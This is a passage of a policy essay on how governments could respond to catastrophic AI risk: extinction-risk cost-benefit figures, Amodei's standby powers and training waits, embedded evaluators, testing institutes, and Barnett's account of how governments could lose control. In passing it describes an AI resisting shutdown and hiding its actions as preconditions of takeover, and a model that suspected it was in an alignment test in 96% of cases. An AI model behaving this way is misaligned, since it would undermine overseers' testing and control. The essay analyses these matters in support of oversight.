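Cost-benefit analysis has the opposite fault, because it lets the danger outweigh everything else. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million. The figure comes from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. If a million people would each pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Applied to about 340 million Americans, this gives:

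340 million × $13 million = $4,420 trillion

$4,420 trillion × 0.38% ≈ $17 trillion

$4,420 trillion × 10% = $442 trillion

The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so even the superforecasters' estimate implies an expected loss of more than half a year's output, and Hubinger's implies almost 15 years' worth. Neither figure includes losses to foreigners or future generations.

In an ordinary analysis, one item this large makes the others irrelevant. At a 10% extinction risk, a rule that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $442 billion. By comparison, the first cuts in the ozone treaty, which were an exceptionally good bargain, had an estimated benefit of $1.3 trillion. Nobody could measure such a small change in extinction risk, so an advocate could justify almost any rule by assuming one. An opponent could justify rejecting the rule by assuming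 that racing ahead of China lowers the risk just as much.

Officials also have reason to doubt the starting figure. The fact that people would pay $13 to avoid a tiny risk does not show what they would pay to avoid certain death, and the country could not pay $4,420 trillion, about 150 times its annual output. Some philosophers would also count all the people who might ever live, which makes the loss practically infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

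Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids some of these problems by asking how much of its income a country should give up to reduce the risk. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of a year's output, through lost economic activity, on a danger that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. By the usual estimates of the value of a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth more than a year's output per person. Jones then allows for the possibility that the spending achieves little. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best level of spending is still at least 1% of national output a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

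For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, or 30,000 times the $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The result depends on two guesses, how large the danger is and how much spending would reduce it. The second guess may be weaker, since researchers do not agree on how to make a frontier model safe. Jones's calculation therefore supports the claim that current spending is too low more strongly than it supports any particular sum.

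The disputed probability matters most for expensive measures. Suppose that pausing AI for a year also delayed medical advances that would have prevented 300,000 American deaths, about a tenth of the annual total. If each life is valued at $13 million, the delay would cost $3.9 trillion. To justify that cost, the pause would have to remove about 1% of the extinction risk if that risk is 10%, but nearly a quarter of it if the risk is 0.38%.

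### Evidence that officials can check

Officials could learn more from the reasons behind an estimate than from the estimate itself. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast interviews, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The two sides seldom disagreed about values or current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. New evidence can bear on both questions, even if it doesn't change the debaters' minds.

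Some of the evidence would come from tests. To take control from people, an AI system would have to plan over long periods without help, hide its actions, get into real-world systems and resist being shut down. Evaluators can test for each ability separately and report whether it is growing. They can also study the conditions Thorstad thinks the power-seeking argument neglects, such as how a system learns its goals and what training it receives.

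Forecasts of nearer events can also help, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them because people can check them against what happens. For example, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman expects people to remain responsible for the major improvements in AI that need new ideas (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Developers' records could show in a year whether this is still true. The questions must be precise, though. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question's detailed terms defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

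The evidence dilemma remains, since a clear result may come late. In the meantime, some measures are worth taking whichever estimate in the table is right. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader who challenged them adds that they should also help if it is high. Incident reporting, independent testing, protection of model weights from theft and rehearsed plans for a shutdown meet both conditions. They cost little compared with a pause, and they would be useful against hackers and faulty agents even if AI never came close to killing everyone. If Hubinger is right, they would probably leave most of the danger in place, so a government that adopts them should also say in advance what evidence would lead it to take stronger measures.

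## Proposals for letting governments act sooner

A government can write into law what evidence will make it act. The US Congress did this in 1977, when it gave the EPA a standby power to protect the ozone layer. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed standby powers over frontier models. He had already complained about slow politics in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

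Most proposals for speeding governments up would either get information to officials earlier or set rules in advance for what they may do with it, and Amodei's plan is meant to do both.

### A power to stop training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. An agency could block the training or use of a model that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

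The last power goes much further than California's SB 53 because it could stop a model before anyone outside the company uses it. The commentator Michael Parekh calls it "something close to a license to train" (Parekh (2026), in *AI*).

Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, the Commerce Department had taken two of his company's models offline without such a process. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, answers that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still prefers that the government make these calls, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

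A fair process also takes time. One compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately but lapses after a week unless the agency shows a judge its evidence. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to justify its controls by June 19, 11 days before it lifted them. The rule would not stop every abuse, since judges often defer to officials on national security.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the process. In September Amodei was also considering a cap on the computing power that companies may use for research on more capable models. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward developers for making models safer. But such thresholds are hard to apply. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low,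 but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An agency would have to decide whether such a finding justified stopping a company's training, and it would have received this one 113 days late. Lifland favours the computing cap, which would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Hours after the plan appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement. The two companies therefore agree on slowing down but not on whether anyone should be able to enforce it.

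### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This would take effect faster than the other proposals because the wait begins automatically and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous.

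Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that still allows the model to be used for safety and security work. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates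 are medians with wide uncertainty, and nobody has yet observed the process they describe.

The estimate for the longer wait is also based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. If it applied only to "significant" improvements, a developer could avoid it by improving a model in many small steps. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had completed the full wait.

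The drawbacks of a delay depend partly on China, whose developers would not have to wait. According to figures from Amodei that Parekh cites, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a two-month delay would use up a sixth to a third of their lead. Lifland thinks even that delay is far too short, because making the risk very small requires many years of slower development and therefore a deal with China. Amodei thinks good choices by companies and governments can make the risk very small, and mentions international coordination only briefly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" but supports Amodei's wish to let states pass stronger laws and to keep companies liable for harm.

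Other critics doubt that there is anything to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who in June saw no cause for concern and thought AI-written code showed only that the technology was helpful. METR's later evidence, described below, weakens that view, though it does not show that progress will run out of control. The sceptics also have less reason than most to oppose this rule, because if the newest model adds little to AI research, a company loses little by keeping it out of that research for two months.

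### Evaluators inside the companies

An agency cannot enforce a threshold or a waiting period if it does not know what a company has trained. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Six people received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work on the premises.

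METR had already begun one assessment at Anthropic in August, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

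In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the assessment. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate reason but would also be a convenient excuse for hiding something embarrassing.

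The access was still useful, because METR read both the public and private versions and could point out the difference. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher true figure plausible.

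Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the law would not accept such ties in a financial auditor, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

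Amodei's law would deal with the last problem by making access compulsory. The other two would remain, because few people can do this work and many of them know one another. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can give a bank orders, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can redact them first. A law could narrow that difference by giving evaluators the right to send unredacted findings directly to a regulator, which could keep trade secrets confidential.

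### Public testing institutes

Governments can also hire their own experts. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, that November. Seven months is very fast for a new public body, and ministers managed it because they needed no legislation to hire researchers. Because it was set up without legislation, the institute has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. It tests unreleased models with developers' agreement.

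Companies may be more open with a tester that cannot punish them, but relying on their goodwill can be slow. Before the European Commission could enforce its rules, it spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Governments could sensibly set up a testing institute first, as Britain did, and add a legal right of access while the staff gain experience.

Access does not guarantee a reliable result, either. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the British institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it otherwise would, so an institute could give false reassurance without knowing it.

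### Planning what to do instead of what to expect

Officials who learn of a danger early still need a way to respond. Mengesha and colleagues propose identifying possible responses using a library of 28 imagined crises, covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each crisis, planners would ask which actions would help, whether a competent government could improvise them in time, and whether anything else could replace them.

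In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible actions and judged that a government could improvise only one of them. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. Biological and cyber attacks looked easier to handle, because governments already have some institutions for them.

Coordination ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, and it takes few resources to arrange. A government can name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and find out in advance whom to call at the developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. Australia had not done this before the Medicare breach. Mengesha and colleagues add that incident-reporting laws are written as if reports will reach a body that can contain and repair the damage, but such a body may not exist.

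The ratings are only illustrative, since the researchers did the rating themselves and rated each action at most twice. The choice of scenarios can also mislead planners. The US government once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. The method also shows what a government should be able to do but not when it should act, so it is no substitute for a standby power with a stated trigger.

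Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that a public authority keep a register in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans stating what they will do if a given event, or trigger, occurs. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Companies would probably resist, because a fixed trigger takes away their discretion. A badly chosen trigger would also either cause false alarms or miss the danger.

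### Could governments lose the means to act?

All these proposals assume that governments will still be able to restrain AI when they decide to. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they may not be. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

The argument is that governments have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model than of containing one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which fill large data centres that inspectors could monitor, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

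Barnett lists 15 ways in which they could lose that chance. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Group | How governments could lose control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Chips spread beyond tracking, more countries make them, or owners defeat the monitoring | Smuggling occurs, but most computing power is still in a few large data centres, and a few factories make almost all advanced chips |
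| **Training limits** | Better algorithms, training spread over many small sites, new methods, or failed limits on research | Algorithms are improving fast, and companies publish research on spread-out training. A wholly new method is speculative |
| **Dangerous models** | A company trains one, its weights get out, or it spreads by itself | Companies are automating AI research. A model that keeps itself running and resists shutdown is still a forecast |
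| **Politics** | Society depends on AI, companies lobby, countries refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or relations between powers break down | Companies lobby heavily, but most Americans want guardrails. Nobody has tried inspections |

The evidence is strongest for progress in algorithms. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a law limits training to 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law. Developers could match a model trained at that limit with a tenth of the computing power after about two years at the slow rate, or after less than seven months at the fast rate. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing how quickly to lower it.

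Barnett rates five of the 15 pathways as almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model's weights. Another six would be difficult to reverse. The other four, including companies' political influence and countries' refusal to allow inspections, are reversible. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

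The weak point of Barnett's proposal is timing. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Without some limit, that reasoning would justify almost any restriction at any date. The proposed regime would monitor large groups of chips and restrict some research, which is a heavy burden if the danger proves small.

Barnett's immediate recommendations have much smaller downsides, and they let governments make the choice later. Governments would record where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, fund research on monitoring them, and make developers report what their models can do. The paper also recommends steering small buyers towards cloud services and away from owning chips, but this has a larger downside than it suggests, because universities and start-ups would become more dependent on a few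 large companies.

### International proposals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so a president could agree without first accepting that the danger was real. The tools would mainly be for checking what other countries are training, which governments would want to be able to do before making any deal.

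Governments have so far promised less than that. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's and Meta's models had both entered other companies' systems that year.

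Shared alerts could still be useful, since a working system might have brought Australia news of the Medicare breach sooner.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That would be unusually quick for a treaty. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention on ozone to the Montreal Protocol. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double more than three times in that year. A modest first treaty, like the one on ozone, would be more realistic than a complete framework.

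### A dangerous ability that spreads in 90 days

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model that can take over the control systems of power and water companies with little human help. The developer's staff start using it on day 0, and customers are due to get it on day 30. On day 90 a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. Suppose also that every proposal above is in force and the developer's own tests reveal the ability at once. The table gives a rough judgement of what each mechanism could do.

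| Mechanism | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standby power** | Stop the model's internal use | Block its release | Stop a stronger American successor, but not recall the foreign model |
| **Waiting period** | Keep the model from helping to build its successor | The same, with no effect on release | Nothing more, unless the agency has extended it |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Alert the regulator | Check the safeguards planned for release | Publish a full assessment, on about day 85 at METR's pace |
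| **Testing institute** | Start testing, with legal access or the developer's consent | Confirm the ability and advise utilities | Test the foreign model without anyone's permission |
| **Prepared response** | Bring the developer and utilities together | Repair the most dangerous flaws | Isolate and restore systems under attack |
| **Chip tracking** | Very little | Very little | Show where someone could train a stronger model, but not stop people running this one |
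| **International agreements** | Send an alert to other governments | Share test results | Coordinate repairs, with the UN framework probably still unfinished |

The first column assumes that the developer notices what the model can do. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach and 83 days to report it. With the same delays, the developer would release the model on day 30 without knowing what it could do, and the government would find out a week before the foreign weights appeared. An agency with a standby power could then act within a day, as Commerce did in June, but most of its useful options would be gone.

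If the warning arrives by day 7, officials must act on test results that are a few days old and may be wrong. They can limit the harm from a false alarm by deciding in stages, as they could have done with the swine flu vaccine. Holding back a model that has no customers yet harms few people, while withdrawing it after day 30 would disrupt hospitals and businesses, as the June order did.

An American agency cannot stop the foreign developer from publishing its model's weights, which limits what these measures can achieve. Once the weights are public, the remaining defences are repaired software and utilities that can recover from an attack. Blocking the American release would still be worthwhile, because it would give the utilities 60 more days to make repairs before outsiders had the ability to carry out such an attack.
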